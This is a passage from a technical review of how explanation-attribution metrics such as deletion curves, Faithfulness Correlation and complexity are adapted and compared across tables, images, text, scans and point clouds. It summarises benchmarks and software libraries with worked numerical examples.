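LayoutLMv3 lost the least performance when the mask token replaced text, a zero embedding replaced spatial position and the mean image replaced the picture. The procedure extends Hase and colleagues' comparison of word replacements, and likewise uses any extra loss of performance as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

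This reasoning only works if every candidate removes the information completely. A blurred patch might disturb the model less than the mean image because part of the page would still be visible, and the procedure would then choose the patch even though it hides less. Information can also remain in another input type. When the mask token replaces a word's text, the printed word is still in the image, although few words would be legible in a full-page image only 224 pixels wide.

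### Why ordered metrics are slow when there are many outputs

Entity recognition produces one output, a label, for each word. Each label needs its own attribution, because the evidence that "Date" is a question on the form differs from the evidence that "Smith" is an answer. The forms in a timing test by Saifullah and colleagues had an average of 179 words to label.

An unordered metric such as Faithfulness Correlation removes a random subset of groups and runs the model once, which gives new outputs for all 179 labels. The evaluator compares each label's change in output with the sum of that label's scores for the removed groups, so the same 200 random subsets work for every label.

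An ordered metric has to start with the highest-scoring group, which may differ between labels, so each label needs its own set of altered inputs. A deletion curve with 200 steps therefore needs 200 × 179 = 35,800 altered inputs for one form.

| Task | Unordered metrics | Ordered metrics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document classification, one output | 193–521 ms | about 3,069 ms | 6–16 |
| Entity recognition, time per output | 10–13 ms | about 2,287 ms | 176–229 |

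At these speeds, evaluating one attribution method on a form with 179 labels takes about two seconds with an unordered metric and almost seven minutes with an ordered one. Saifullah and colleagues classify Faithfulness Estimation as ordered, but their formula removes each group separately, so one set of runs should be enough for all the labels, as with an unordered metric.

Attribution methods differ in the same way. Occlusion ran up to 189 times faster when all the labels shared its altered inputs. Integrated Gradients ran only 1.5 to 1.7 times faster, because it still has to trace each label's output back through the network.

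### Which metrics agreed and which failed

Saifullah and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by each metric and measured how well the rankings agreed. They found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics:

- AOPC, the average fall in the output along the deletion curve
- ABPC, the area between the curves for removing the most important and the least important groups first
- Sufficiency, which they calculate by adding groups back to the baseline input
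- Faithfulness Estimation, the correlation between each group's score and the effect of removing it
- Faithfulness Correlation.

Faithfulness Correlation is unordered, so evaluators can use it in place of the slower metrics with little effect on the rankings. It also ranked the methods similarly with 20%, 40% or 60% of the groups removed. Among complexity metrics, entropy, Sparseness and the share of groups with non-negligible scores were moderately correlated (0.54 to 0.66).

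Agreement among the five metrics is weaker evidence than it looks because they all used the same groups and baselines, so an unsuitable baseline could skew them all in the same way. The attribution methods used those baselines too. Faithfulness Estimation measures the effect of removing one group at a time, which is also how Feature Ablation calculates its scores. Feature Ablation and Occlusion, a similar method, did far better than the other methods on this metric. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that Occlusion is the most faithful method overall, but its lead may partly reflect its similarity to the metric. Many of the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

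**Monotonicity** was one of two metrics that agreed with none of the others. It starts from the baseline input and adds groups from the lowest score to the highest, giving 1 if the output never falls and 0 otherwise. It was almost always 0, and Saifullah and colleagues explain that even a little noise in the curve is enough to cause this. They added 1% of the groups at a time, so the curve had about 100 steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a small dip, the chance of a curve with no dips would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

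Monotonicity has a more basic problem with evidence against the prediction. In the film review from the first section, "dull" has a score of −0.3 because it lowers the output for "positive". Adding it should make the output fall, so even a perfect attribution would get 0.

**Infidelity** is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. It was nearly the same for every method except the two that use attention weights. Saifullah and colleagues do not explain why, but their formula suggests a cause. It replaces the entire input with a slightly noisy baseline in every sample, so it never tests one group against another, and the actual change barely varies. If the predicted changes are small, the actual change determines almost all of the infidelity. For example, if the output falls by 0.600 and two methods predict falls of 0.001 and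 0.004, their infidelity is 0.359 and 0.355.

The results for Sensitivity-N support this explanation. Sensitivity-N also uses a squared difference, but it removes random subsets of groups instead of disturbing the whole input, and its correlations with the other faithfulness metrics were about 0.5 to 0.65. The problem is therefore probably how the evaluators altered the input, not the squared difference.

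### Regression: which changes count

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a price, so the evaluator has to redefine which changes in the output count in an explanation's favour. Shanklin and colleagues note that metrics which reward a change in one direction need this to be stated. The evaluator also needs a common scale, because a fall of £10,000 is large for a car but small for a house.

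*BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for tables, ranks features by the absolute value of their scores, because both positive and negative contributions help to determine a predicted quantity. Suppose a model values a house at £300,000 and the baseline house at £200,000. The house's size adds £120,000, a noisy road subtracts £40,000 and a garden adds £20,000. The absolute values put the road ahead of the garden. If the features are ranked by signed score instead, the road comes last, and the prediction curve moves sharply again at the end, when the most negative features are removed.

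Absolute values correct the ranking, but contributions can still cancel out when the evaluator removes features one after another.

| Order of removal | Predicted price (£ thousands) | Average distance from £300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scores: size, garden, road | 300, 180, 160, 200 | £120,000 |
| Absolute scores: size, road, garden | 300, 180, 220, 200 | £100,000 |

A metric that gives higher scores for larger changes would score the signed order higher, even though the road affects the price more than the garden. Removing one feature at a time avoids the cancellation, because the changes of £120,000, £40,000 and £20,000 then match the absolute scores. However, the signed order is the right one for explaining what keeps the price high.

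*XpertAI* (2024) describes a version of the deletion metric that uses the area between the deletion curve and a straight line from the original output to the baseline output. The line represents a random order, so the area measures how much better the attribution's order is than random.

Recent studies handle differences in target scale in two ways. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* standardises the target values before training, so the model's output is in standard deviations for bicycle hire, house prices and wine quality. It also ranks features by absolute score. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a rank correlation, which has no units. On house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71, compared with about 0 for random attributions. On wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated, SHAP scored only 0.29 and LIME 0.31.

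### Segmentation: turning a mask into one number

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, or every voxel (a small cube) of a 3D scan. A deletion curve needs a single output, so the evaluator has to combine thousands of labels into one number.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) uses the average probability of a class over the region people have marked as that class. One test covers the highest-scoring 20% of pixels inside the region, and a separate test covers the highest-scoring 20% outside it. For example, if the average probability of "dog" falls from 0.80 to 0.50 in the first test, the on-target drop is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. If it falls from 0.80 to 0.72 in the second, the off-target drop is 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10. The "leakage" is the off-target drop divided by the on-target drop, here 0.10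 / 0.375 = 0.27, and lower is better.

The on-target drop is a normal faithfulness test, but leakage, like localisation metrics, can penalise correct attributions. If the model relies on the grass, an attribution that correctly ranks the grass highest among the areas outside the dog has more leakage than one that wrongly highlights a patch of sky, because covering the sky does not change the model's output.

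Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, compare the new mask with the model's original mask instead of a human one. They study a model that finds lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans, and they reduce its output to one number in four ways:

- the model's support for voxels that were in the original mask
- a penalty for its support for newly marked voxels
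- the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the two masks divided by their combined size
- a soft version of Dice, which rewards support for the original voxels and penalises support for new ones.

For example, if the original mask has 100 voxels and the model keeps 60 of them and adds none, the Dice score is 2 × 60 / (100 + 60) = 0.75. The four numbers have different ranges, so Brioso and colleagues also rescale each deletion curve to run from 1 for the full scan to 0 for a scan with everything removed.

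They found that grouping features into regular blocks often gave the best scores on the deletion metrics, but groups made of whole organs were easier for clinicians to interpret.

Some segmentation models also take several images as input. In few-shot segmentation, a model segments a new image using a few example images and their masks. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) examines which parts of the examples influenced the result, so its deletion and insertion tests alter only the examples.

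### Generated text: scoring a whole answer

A language model generates an answer token by token, so the evaluator has to define what counts as a change in the whole answer. Researchers have tried tracking the probability of the original answer, comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and generating a new answer.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) takes the first approach and adds up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is −1.02. If removing a word from the prompt reduces the second probability to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.63.

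Long answers have lower sums than short ones, so *Saliency-R1* (2026), which evaluates a model that answers in text about an image, uses the mean instead. It rescales the mean so that the original image scores 1 and a blank image scores 0. If the mean is −0.3 for the original image, −1.5 for the blank one and −0.9 after a removal, the rescaled output is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5.

Both papers calculate the probability of the model's original answer, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The token "York" may be likely after "New" even if the evaluator has removed every mention of the city from the prompt. The measure can therefore underestimate how much the answer depended on the prompt.

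Huang and Chan compare the probabilities of every possible next token before and after a removal, using the Hellinger distance. This is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. With only two possible tokens, a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) gives a distance of 0.32. For longer answers, they calculate the metric at every fifth token and average the results.

Their version of comprehensiveness divides the distance the output moves when some words are removed by the distance it moves for an all-zero input. The result can exceed 1 because removing some of the words may change the output more than removing all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one method averaged 2.40, which suggests that the all-zero input is a poor reference point there.

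Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore generates a new text after each removal and uses a second model to check whether the new text still implies a chosen sentence from the original. The score is high if it does and low if the new text contradicts the sentence. The calculation leaves out the neutral option, so even a text that doesn't mention the fact is scored on this scale between contradiction and implication. The paper also notes that models can write plausible text from memory after losing the relevant part of the prompt, which limits how much any removal can change the result.

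### Uncertainty: when removal creates what it should reduce

An uncertainty attribution shows which features make a model's prediction uncertain. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) measures uncertainty by running a network many times with random parts switched off and taking the variance of its predictions. It also computes an attribution for each run, and a feature's uncertainty score is the variance of its attribution scores across the runs. If alcohol content scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three runs predicting a wine's quality, while acidity scores 0.3 each time, only alcohol contributes to the uncertainty.

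The deletion curve now tracks the variance as the evaluator replaces the highest-scoring features. A lower area is better, because removing the sources of uncertainty should make the model more certain. But Schiller and colleagues warn that the altered input may be out of distribution, which creates new uncertainty. This problem is worse here than for ordinary predictions, because a good uncertainty estimate should rise on unfamiliar inputs, so even a faithful attribution could get a bad score.

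To measure the stability of ordinary attributions, evaluators compare inputs that have the same predicted class. Schiller and colleagues instead compare inputs whose variances differ by less than 0.05.

They also propose a test that adds uncertainty instead of removing it. They move one feature to four standard deviations above its mean and check whether it rises in the uncertainty ranking. The relative rank improvement is (old rank − new rank) / old rank, so a rise from fourth to first gives 0.75. A fall from first to fourth gives −3, so a few large falls can outweigh many rises in the average.

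Schiller and colleagues included sampling-based versions of SHAP and LIME to check the metrics. Their uncertainty calculation is not valid for methods that use random sampling, so a good metric should give these two worse scores than the others. The table shows the results for wine quality.

| Metric | Better | Three non-sampling methods | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability (rank correlation between repeated runs) | Higher | 0.96–0.97 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
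| Relative rank improvement | Higher | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Area under the deletion curve | Lower | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Relative input stability | Lower | 24–26 | 4.5 | 510 |

Repeatability and rank improvement clearly separated the unsuitable methods from the rest, but the deletion curve barely did. SHAP had the best score on the stability metric, and Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme samples dominated the metric's averages.

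## Whether scores and rankings carry over between data types

The deletion areas for the film review (0.59) and the photograph (0.30) weren't directly comparable, but a metric could still rank attribution methods in the same order on reviews as on photographs. For example, if every text score were 0.2 higher than the equivalent image score, the scores wouldn't be directly comparable, but the ranking of methods would be the same.

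### Complexity scores grow with the number of feature groups

Entropy, the usual measure of complexity, depends on the number of feature groups. An attribution that spreads its score evenly over n groups has an entropy of ln n. That is 2.30 for a table row with 10 columns, 5.28 for a photograph divided into 196 patches, and 10.82 for the same photograph treated as 50,176 pixels. All three attributions are equally uninformative because none singles out any group, but the raw scores make the photograph's explanations look more complex than the table row's.

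Dividing the entropy by ln n gives every even attribution a score of 1. It doesn't make lower scores comparable.

| Attribution | 10 columns | 196 patches | 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all the groups | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even over half the groups | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Even over five groups | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Dividing by ln n keeps neither the middle row nor the bottom row constant. The middle row should be constant if complexity means the share of the input that an explanation uses, and the bottom row should be if it means the number of things to read.

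The result can change even for a single heatmap, depending on whether the evaluator counts patches or pixels. If the scores are spread evenly over a dog that fills exactly 49 patches, the divided entropy is 0.74 for patches and 0.87 for pixels. The evaluator can avoid this difference by raising e to the power of the entropy, which gives the effective number of groups, and dividing that by the total number. The result is 25% for both patches (49) and pixels (12,544). However, no conversion can show whether five columns are as easy to take in as five patches.

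Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, that the three complexity metrics they tested treat each pixel separately, and so score a few scattered pixels as less complex than one compact region. Grad-CAM and similar methods, which produce smooth patches of colour, therefore ranked as more complex than their heatmaps look. Klein and colleagues suspect that the metrics are better suited to the tiny images their inventors tested them on than to full-size photographs.

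### Rescaling the deletion curve

The highest and lowest possible areas under a deletion curve also vary with the model and the input. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with a related measure, the average fall in the output as features are removed, for which higher is better. They compare two linear models that each have four features, all equal to 1, and an output of 1.0. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. A perfect attribution scores 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second relies on fewer features.

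Interactions between features can affect scores even more. Edin and colleagues describe one model that needs either of two features to be present and another that needs both. Depending on the order in which features are removed, the average fall ranges from 0.325 to 0.60 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second. The best possible attribution for the first model therefore scores worse than the worst possible one for the second.

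Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by its own limits:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For an area, where lower is better, the equivalent formula is (highest − area) / (highest − lowest). If each part contributes a fixed amount, the earlier examples of a loan application, a four-word review and a dog photograph show the effect.

| | Loan row | Review | Photograph |
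|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.375 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Lowest possible area | 0.375 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Highest possible area | 0.625 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Normalised score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three areas looked very different, but each attribution had ranked its groups perfectly.

Finding the limits takes many runs of the model, because the number of possible orders grows from 24 for four features to about 479 million for 12. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the few best partial orders at each step. If it keeps five, each limit takes about 96,000 runs for 196 patches and over six billion for 50,176 pixels, so rescaling is practical for patches and words but not for single pixels.

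In tests on language models, the highest possible score on one data set averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Rescaling scores to the range possible for each input significantly changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Rescaling keeps attribution methods in the same order on a single input, because it stretches all their scores equally, but it can change the order of their averages. Suppose one review's scores can only range from 0.2 to 0.3 and another's from 0.1 to 0.9. Method A scores 0.30 and 0.60, and method B scores 0.22 and 0.70. B has the higher raw average (0.46 to 0.45), but A has the higher rescaled average (0.81 to 0.48), because rescaling gives the two reviews equal weight.

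Rescaling doesn't remove two differences between data types. First, the replacements still aren't equivalent, because the limits depend on whichever replacement the evaluator chose. Edin and colleagues, for example, used a mask token for most models but an end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, which has no mask token. Second, chance plays a larger part in short inputs. A random order of four columns is perfect one time in 24, whereas a random order of 196 patches almost never comes close. A normalised score of 0.9 is therefore more impressive for the photograph, and evaluators should compare it with the scores of random orders for the same input.

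### Five metrics on 32 tables

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues tested how metrics behave on real tables. They trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on 32 data sets with 4 to 1,776 features each. They explained the predictions with LIME, Feature Ablation and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, and scored the attributions with five metrics. One metric, Selectivity, is a deletion test that Quantus offers only for images, so they had to reshape the table rows to use it.

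The results were grouped into ten bands by model accuracy. The table shows the range of the band averages for rows that all three models classified correctly.

| Metric | Better | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | Higher | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | Lower | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average Sensitivity | Lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
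| Max Sensitivity | Lower | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |
| Complexity (entropy) | Lower | 2.43 to 4.43 | 2.57 to 4.69 | 1.48 to 3.10 |

Feature Ablation's lead on Faithfulness Estimate is weak evidence of its quality. Its individual results were often between 0.98 and 1.00, and Pereira and colleagues suggest this is because the method and the metric work in similar ways. If both removed features the same way, the correlation would be exactly 1 for any model. The similarity may also have helped Feature Ablation on scanned documents. It scored far above LIME on Faithfulness Estimate, but the three methods were almost tied on Selectivity, which removes the columns cumulatively.

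Of the five metrics, complexity correlated most strongly with the number of features (0.71), as expected from its limit of ln n. The highest complexity for any method was 7.19, which requires at least 1,300 features, so it almost certainly came from the data set with 1,776 features, where the limit is 7.48. Complexity also tended to be higher for more accurate models, but Pereira and colleagues warn that the data sets in the higher accuracy bands may simply have had more features.

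In three of the ten bands, the stability results show LIME's Max Sensitivity slightly below its Average Sensitivity, with no explanation. A maximum can't be lower than the average of the same numbers, so the two metrics must have been computed with different random changes or different settings.

The samples were also small. For each class, Pereira and colleagues chose five rows that all the models classified correctly and five that all of them got wrong. Most of the data sets have two classes, so a typical one contributed about ten rows to each group. That is enough to show the large gap on Faithfulness Estimate but not to rank methods that are almost tied on a particular data set.

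### The same metrics on images and text

In 2023, Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, applied one set of faithfulness metrics to nine image classifiers and five language models. The inputs were 5,000 photographs and a standard set of film reviews. They used five metrics:

- the average fall in the output when the most important features go first
- the area between that curve and the one for removing the least important features first
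- the similarity between an attribution and the average attribution for several models
- infidelity
- agreement with coloured patches that they had painted on the photographs and trained a model to rely on.

The metrics often disagreed. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best area between the curves, 0.424, while a random attribution scored 0.008. On the average fall in output, however, it came last of the three real methods, with 0.628, barely above the random attribution's 0.599. Across all models and methods, the correlation between these two metrics was only 0.29.

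Li and colleagues publish a combined score for each method on each model, but they don't calculate how closely the image and text rankings agree. Five methods were scored on both image transformers and language models, two types of model with similar internal designs. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, ranked third or fourth on all four image transformers and last on all five language models. Integrated Gradients was in the bottom three on every image transformer but ranked first or second on four of the five language models. Two versions of a method designed for transformers took the top two places on every image transformer, but on only one language model.

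This is the most direct evidence that rankings differ between images and text, but the change in order may partly come from a change in metrics. The combined score for images includes all five metrics, whereas Li and colleagues chart only the first three for text. They suggest a different cause for SmoothGrad, which is that the right amount of noise to add to word embeddings is hard to find. They also warn that LIME's good results on text partly reflect its similarity to the removal metrics, the same advantage that Feature Ablation had on tables.

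### Photographs, body scans and point clouds

Klein and colleagues built a larger benchmark, LATEC, covering photographs, three-dimensional medical scans (volumes) and point clouds (sets of points in space that describe an object's surface). They tested 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics, using three data sets and three models for each data type. They left out language because it has its own methods and metrics, which would make comparisons on this scale infeasible.

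They conclude that the rankings depend heavily on the data type but usually carry over between data sets and models of the same type. Their published ranks make it possible to measure this. The table gives the rank correlation between data types for the 14 methods that they tested on all three. (These correlations are an original calculation.)

| Metric | Photographs and volumes | Photographs and point clouds | Volumes and point clouds |
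|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Insertion | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| Max Sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

With only 14 methods, a correlation below about 0.54 could easily be due to chance. By that standard, the deletion and stability rankings carried over from photographs to volumes, but none of the rankings carried over to point clouds. The insertion ranking didn't carry over between any two data types. LIME had the worst insertion score of the 17 methods on photographs and the best of the 14 on point clouds.

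Three other faithfulness metrics, including Faithfulness Correlation, can't be included in this comparison. On volumes, all three give the same ranking of the 17 methods, and it nearly matches the order the methods are listed in, which suggests that the scores were tied or missing.

A ranking can change while the metric still works, because the explanation methods themselves may be better or worse on the new data. Klein and colleagues think LIME did badly on photographs and volumes because it has to score large blocks of the input whose boundaries are hard to choose. This is easier on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions. Klein and colleagues also note that Grad-CAM's heatmaps are much coarser on volumes than on photographs, and its faithfulness was worse on volumes.

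Evaluators' choices may also contribute to differences in rankings between data types. Picard and colleagues showed that changing the baseline alone can reorder methods on a single set of photographs, and a different data type usually requires a different baseline. Stability results also differ between tables and images. On tables, Pereira and colleagues found that LIME had better Max Sensitivity than Feature Ablation in every accuracy band, but in LATEC, LIME ranked below Occlusion, a close relative of Feature Ablation, on all three data types. Either LIME is more stable on tables, or the two teams' settings explain the difference.

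### Rankings that change within one data type

Before blaming a change in ranking on the data type, an evaluator needs to know how much rankings vary between data sets of the same type. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) measured this on eight image data sets, ranging from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels to photographs of 224 × 224, using 256 correctly classified images from each.

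Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, which attributes changes in a network's internal values relative to a baseline, with DeepSHAP, a slower version that averages over several baselines. DeepSHAP did better on 60–80% of large photographs according to most metrics, but DeepLIFT did better on most handwritten digits according to almost all the metrics. Another method, XRAI, passed the parameter randomisation test on the digits but failed it on other data sets. They conclude that people should evaluate attribution methods separately for each use.

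Klein and colleagues were more optimistic about rankings carrying over between data sets of the same type, but they expect this only if the data sets have similar dimensions and characteristics. The two findings are compatible because a photograph has 64 times as many pixels as an image of a digit.

Gevaert and colleagues also ran their metrics on four tables and found that the correlations between metrics varied strongly from one table to another. Saifullah and colleagues, by contrast, found that on scanned documents the metrics agreed with each other in largely the same way across classification, entity recognition and question answering.

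Two metrics behaved differently on tables for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attributions. One counts how many features the evaluator must remove before the predicted class changes. If a model has only two classes, a row with every feature removed has about an even chance of keeping the original prediction. When it does, no order of removal can change the prediction, so every method gets the same score for that row. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this is why the metric separated methods less well on the two tables with two classes.

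The number of features also affects the parameter randomisation test. Gevaert and colleagues take the absolute correlation between attributions before and after randomising the model's parameters, and treat anything above 0.2 as a failure. Of their four tables, the Adult census data had noticeably higher values than the others, though still below 0.25. They point out that it has the fewest features, so a high correlation is more likely by chance. A rough calculation supports this. For two unrelated rankings of n features, the average absolute correlation is about √(2 / (π(n − 1))), which is 0.22 for the 14 columns of the census data, 0.06 for 196 image patches and 0.004 for 50,176 pixels. A threshold of 0.2 is therefore generous for photographs, but would fail a faultless method on many rows of a small table.

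### Tests where the right answer is known

If a method's rank changes between data types, a known-answer test can show whether the method got worse. The test compares the method's attributions with the correct ones, which the evaluator knows in advance for the chosen model or data set.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) built tests with known correct scores for three data types. They started from computer-drawn birds with separate parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The people who created the birds had included incomplete ones in the training data, so a picture without wings is not out of distribution. The correct score for the wings is the drop in the model's output when they are removed.

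For images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. For time series, they recorded the distance from the centre of each silhouette to points along its outline, which produced up to 1,251 values. Removing the wings from the picture changes the corresponding part of the series. For tables, they used rows of three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The correct score for a column is the drop in the output when the value in that column falls by one step.

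They measured the overlap between each attribution and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | Not tested |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The gradient scores almost perfectly on tables mainly because of how the test defines the correct answer. The test uses the change in output for a very small step, which is almost exactly what the gradient measures. Other methods measure a column's whole contribution compared with a baseline, which can be very different. For example, the training labels depend on 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2). For the row (1, 0.5, 0.5), reducing x₁ by one small step barely changes this sum, so the test gives x₁ a score near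 zero. But x₁ contributes 0.50 of the 0.77 total, so a method with a baseline of zero would rightly rank it first.

The correct answer therefore means something different for the birds, where a whole part disappears, than for the tables, where a value shifts slightly. The test covers three data types, but it can't show whether a method is equally good on all three. How values are grouped into features also matters. Kernel SHAP treated every value in the time series as a separate feature, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues offer as one reason for its very low score.

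Even when the answer is known, the evaluator has to choose how to compare an attribution with it. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap but the best score, 0.93, on a measure of how well an attribution separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. It had found the bird without identifying which parts of it mattered. The plain gradient scored 0.50 on the same measure, no better than chance.

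### Models built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) go further by setting the parameters of small neural networks by hand, so they know exactly how each network works. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, as a unit test does in software. In one network, a feature cancels out the effect of another, and in a second, a value of zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero would. They obtain the correct scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero.

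Almost every method gave exact scores for a simple weighted sum, but some methods made errors on the other networks. When features cancelled out, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that samples Shapley values. DeepLIFT gave large scores to features that had no effect on the predicted class, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the widely used Captum library applied in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it.

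For text, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed one-token response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A good attribution should put its whole score on that word. On the most reliable version of the model, Feature Ablation put 100% of the score there, Shapley sampling 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. Integrated Gradients had been exact on the weighted sum, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it fails on text because there are no real inputs halfway between two tokens. Because the model's behaviour is known, the low score is good evidence that the method itself works worse on text, at least with this baseline.

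The image tests are less conclusive because the networks learned their own rules. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on varied backgrounds and measured the share of the score that fell inside the shape. The share was about 95% for one type of network and about 70% for a vision transformer. As in the example of the dog and the grass, the lower share could reflect either the model or the explanation.

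Results on an artificial task may not predict results on a real one. When Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary network to reproduce the cancelling features, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They think the handmade network concentrates the conflict in a few units where the gradient drops to zero, while a trained network spreads it out. The tables in these tests also had only 3 to 20 features, with none of the correlated columns that make removal difficult in practice. Known-answer tests are good for finding definite errors, such as the fault in Captum, but they can't be used to rank methods for a bank's real model.

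### What would show that an adapted metric still works

Suppose a programmer adapts deletion from photographs to table rows. Getting the same ranking of attribution methods on both would be weak evidence that it still measures faithfulness, because a shared bias, such as Feature Ablation's resemblance to the metric, could produce it. A different ranking would be weak evidence against it, since the methods may really perform differently. A better test would hold the quality of the attributions fixed and check whether the metric detects it:

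1. Build models for both data types that follow the same known rule and have the same number of feature groups.
2. Start from the correct attribution and damage it in stages, for example by swapping more and more of the scores.
3. Score every version with the metric, and check that the scores get steadily worse as the damage increases.
4. Include an attribution that highlights what people would expect but the model ignores, and check that it scores badly.
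5. Repeat this with other plausible baselines, other numbers of groups, and rules in which features interact.

In the loan example, swapping income and debt raises the area from 0.375 to 0.425, and reversing the whole order raises it to 0.625. A model that gave four image patches the same contributions should produce the same three areas. If the areas rose with the damage for patches but not for columns, the adapted metric would have failed, probably because of its replacement values. If both rose steadily under all the conditions in step 5, that would be strong evidence that the metric measures the same property on both data types.

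*XAI-Units* already contains many of the models needed to test whether deletion and Faithfulness Correlation identify the correct attributions. But Lee and colleagues, like Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, use known correct attributions to grade attribution methods and do not test these metrics.

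## Which software libraries can evaluate which data

Most evaluators install an existing library rather than write attribution metrics from scratch, so the metrics they report depend on what the library offers for their type of data. A library's list of supported data types can mislead them. The library may produce attributions for text or tables but have no metrics to evaluate them, or its metrics may run on such data but return scores that mean little.

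### Producing attributions and evaluating them

Captum mainly produces attributions and Quantus mainly evaluates them. In Quantus' *Getting Started* guide, the user computes attributions with Captum, stores them as an array of numbers, and passes the array to Quantus with the model, the inputs and their labels. Quantus can also call Captum and two similar libraries itself, although it doesn't offer every method they contain.

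Hedström and colleagues compared four libraries and counted two metrics in Captum, two in AIX 360 (IBM's collection of explanation tools), one in TorchRay and 27 in Quantus. They left out several well-known explanation libraries, including Alibi and dalex, because these had no metrics. Salesforce says its OmniXAI library explains models for tables, images, text and time series, but the comparison in *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists no evaluation module for it. Anyone who chose OmniXAI for its range of data types would still need another library to test the explanations.

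A library's metrics can run on a data type without being valid for it, because software handles every input as an array of numbers. Suppose the words in "Truly superb acting throughout" are numbers 310, 4,120, 872 and 1,954 in a language model's vocabulary. A metric written for pixels might replace "superb" with the average of the four, 1,814. The program would run and the model's output would probably change, but the metric would have replaced "superb" with whatever unrelated word has that number. A metric is valid for text only if its feature groups, replacements and small changes make sense for words.

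### Seventeen libraries in 2022

*Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the software available in December 2022 and found 17 libraries with at least one metric for explanations. The search covered GitHub, the wider web and one conference programme. Twelve of the libraries were mainly for evaluation, and the other five mainly produced explanations. Eleven supported images and nine supported tables.

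They identified 86 metrics and sorted them by 12 criteria for a good explanation. The table shows how many metrics they found for feature-importance explanations, their term for attributions other than heatmaps.

| Criterion | What it tests | Images | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
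| Continuity | Stability under small changes | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Compactness | How short the explanation is | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Coherence | Agreement with expert knowledge or with other explanation methods | 3 | 7 | 1 |

For heatmaps, which Le and colleagues counted separately, the libraries had 19 correctness metrics for images, 10 for tables and none for text. No library had a stability metric for text, whatever the type of explanation.

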